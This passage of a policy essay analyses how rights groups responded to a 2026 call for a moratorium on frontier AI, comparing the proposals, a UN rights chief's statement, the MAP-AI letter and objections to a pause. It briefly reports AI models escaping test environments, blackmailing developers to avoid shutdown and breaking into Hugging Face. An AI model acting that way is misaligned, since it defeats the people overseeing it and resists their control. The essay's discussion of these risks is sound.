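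- Governments should impose the moratorium immediately and start negotiating a binding international agreement.
- AI companies should stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models and should cooperate with independent regulators.
- Investors should pause financing for frontier AI, disclose how much they have invested and press the companies they own to stop.

The moratorium would end only after governments and companies had met five conditions. Independent experts would have to certify advanced models before release, against international standards for safety and human rights, and confirm that people could contain them and shut them down. Companies would have to publish their spending on safety, their serious incidents and their failed tests. They would also have a continuing duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives could face civil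 and criminal liability. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI improving itself too fast to contain. Critical sectors such as health and finance would need strict controls on AI.

### How much would stop, and for how long?

The September call is much broader than the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
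| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments still have to choose | No end date |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| WeMove petition, August 2026 | Development of dangerous AI systems | Independent evaluators have proof of safety |
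| Moratorium call, September 2026 | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | Five conditions are met |

The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm to humans". A definition based on harm fits the rights approach well, but it would be hard to enforce. An inspector can measure how much computing power a company used to train a model, but people would argue at length over each model's "potential" harm. The definition would surely cover the models that broke into Hugging Face, but it is less clear whether it covers an older chatbot that gives millions of people bad medical advice.

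Taken literally, the word "deployment" in the proposal would require companies to switch off models that people already use at work, in hospitals and for translating official letters. The signatories may have meant only new releases. A government would have to choose between these readings before adopting the proposal, because they would have very different consequences.

The conditions also cover both catastrophic risk and human rights. Even if researchers found a reliable way to keep models under control, the moratorium would continue until companies had legal duties to prevent rights abuses and environmental damage. This gives rights groups some protection against bargains like the EU's July 2026 amendment, which postponed mainly the rules they cared about.

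It could also make an international deal harder to reach. The Delhi declaration probably won wide support partly because it required so little. China and the United States might agree to prohibit uncontrollable self-improvement because it threatens them both, but they are less likely to accept criminal liability for executives who violate human rights. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is only a few years away would probably prefer to reach a narrow agreement now and negotiate the other conditions later.

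### The UN rights chief and the MAP-AI letter

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already endorsed part of the safety advocates' case. On 7 September 2026, he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said an AI was "too powerful" if it escaped its test environment or blackmailed developers to avoid being turned off. He asked the countries that develop AI or supply its parts to agree on red lines, and complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over the technology. A week later he again asked for urgent action, EUalive's *UN rights chief* reported.

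Türk's test depends on what a model does, regardless of who uses it or which right it affects, so it resembles a safety researcher's threshold more than a lawyer's complaint. It shows that a senior human-rights official can treat loss of control as a rights problem and still make the usual criticism of corporate power. But he asked for limits on what AI may do, which is a smaller demand than a halt to all frontier development.

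Another group of rights advocates published a more cautious letter on 2 October, three days after the moratorium call. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Centering human rights in AI governance* summarises the letter, which came from MAP-AI, a project on wider participation in AI governance that a research centre at National Law University Delhi runs with the Global Network Initiative. The initiative brings technology companies together with rights groups, academics and investors, so some of its members would lose money from a moratorium.

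The MAP-AI signatories welcome the attention to AI's risks, including warnings from company leaders and staff. They insist that these concerns should reinforce, not displace, attention to long-documented harms such as biased results, the exploitation of data workers and surveillance. This is a mild version of the distraction claim, because the signatories warn against displacement but don't claim that it has already happened.

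The letter calls for AI rules that are based on international human-rights law, made through open procedures, well justified and narrow in scope. It favours several connected initiatives over one comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. The summary does not mention a moratorium, so the letter is not a reply to the September call. But anyone who accepts its principles would find it hard to support an immediate worldwide halt that governments impose before consulting the people affected.

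In November, Pielemeier (2026), the head of the Global Network Initiative, compared the MAP-AI letter with three other recent texts in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*: the employees' statement and two letters about independent evaluation. He counted 84 signatories for MAP-AI, mainly from outside the richer countries. He found that all four texts support independent oversight but that relatively few people signed more than one, which he took as a sign of poor coordination. He did not include the moratorium call, although it appeared in the same weeks and came from a coalition of similar size.

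### An American comparison: Fight for the Future

Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group, took a position between dismissing the warnings and demanding a halt. Its director, Evan Greer, responded to the company leaders on 14 September in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She said the industry could not regulate itself and people could hardly trust anything its billionaires said, but that the technology really was dangerous. She considered unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

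Greer asked Congress for strict regulation to address existing harm and prevent future harm, but she did not ask for a moratorium. Her statement is a useful comparison because her group does much the same work as EDRi's members. It also shows that a digital-rights organisation can distrust the people making an argument and still accept much of what they say. It is not evidence of whether the European groups agree.

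### Did positions move?

On the available evidence, support for a pause or ban has come more from new organisations joining the debate than from the main European groups changing their minds. Many supporters of the moratorium work on labour, the environment or press freedom, and the two European petitions came from organisations that took no part in the 2023 arguments.

It is hard to tell what EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now themselves concluded from the break-ins. AlgorithmWatch attacked extinction warnings as an industry strategy in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident, so that criticism can't show how the group reacted. EDRi needs time to agree on common positions, and barely ten weeks have passed since the moratorium call, so silence from the network would not mean that it opposes a moratorium.

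Two EDRi members, Open Rights Group and Privacy International, have set out demands since the summer, in the December letter about a British AI bill. The letter leaves out frontier models, so the break-ins do not seem to have changed what the two groups asked for in it.

Connected by Data has come closest to changing its position. It helped coordinate the 2023 letter against the Bletchley agenda, but later signed the red-lines appeal, which warns of engineered pandemics and of people losing meaningful control over AI. The two positions are compatible, since the appeal also warns of systematic human-rights violations, but the organisation was evidently willing to support a campaign run by safety advocates.

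Media Rights Agenda, which is not European, moved from supporting red lines to supporting a full moratorium within about a year. This may be an example of how the events of 2026 pushed organisations towards stronger measures. It does not show that sceptics changed sides, because the group already took severe risks seriously when it signed the first appeal.

Rights advocates are now willing to use a wider range of arguments. At Bletchley, the civil society statement published by the AI Now Institute called for regulation, and its examples were automated management, benefit decisions and biometrics. In 2026, a rights coalition cited existential risk and entry-level jobs in the same paragraph to support a single demand.

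### Objections from within the rights movement

Greer said lawmakers should not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies, and both objections apply to many versions of a pause. If governments stop only the training of new models, whoever has the best model at the time keeps that lead and can go on selling it. The signatories of the moratorium call avoid this problem by including sale and deployment, but that would take useful tools away from people. A pause is harder to enforce on open models, because a government would have to act against the people who had already downloaded them or the websites that share the files.

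A pause or ban also raises a worry about enforcement, because someone would have to check what data centres around the world are running and who is buying large numbers of chips. Supervising a few dozen very large sites need not affect ordinary people's privacy, but searching private computers for forbidden models would. The MAP-AI signatories warn against both "inappropriate government action" and companies capturing their regulators. A rights lawyer would accept monitoring only if a law limited it to what the danger required and a court could review it.

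States could also exempt themselves from a moratorium. The moratorium call makes separate demands of companies and investors, but not of armies or intelligence services, which are among the AI users that rights groups fear most. Governments have often exempted national security from AI rules. A halt that applied only to commercial models might leave militaries with the most advanced systems, under less public scrutiny than before.

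Another objection is that a frontier moratorium would not cover much of what the groups fight. The Dutch child-benefit scandal did not involve a frontier model, and most facial recognition does not use one. The fifth condition of the September call, on critical sectors, may cover some of these systems, but governments would have to meet it only to restart frontier development. A government with no frontier companies of its own would lose little by leaving its welfare algorithms unchanged.

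Someone who thinks the danger is both large and close could still make a rights-based case for a moratorium, because the right to life obliges states to protect people from serious threats they know about. The usual proportionality test would then favour the narrowest halt that works. Such a halt might stop the training of models above a set capability, leave existing models in use, and require parliaments to vote on renewal by a fixed date.
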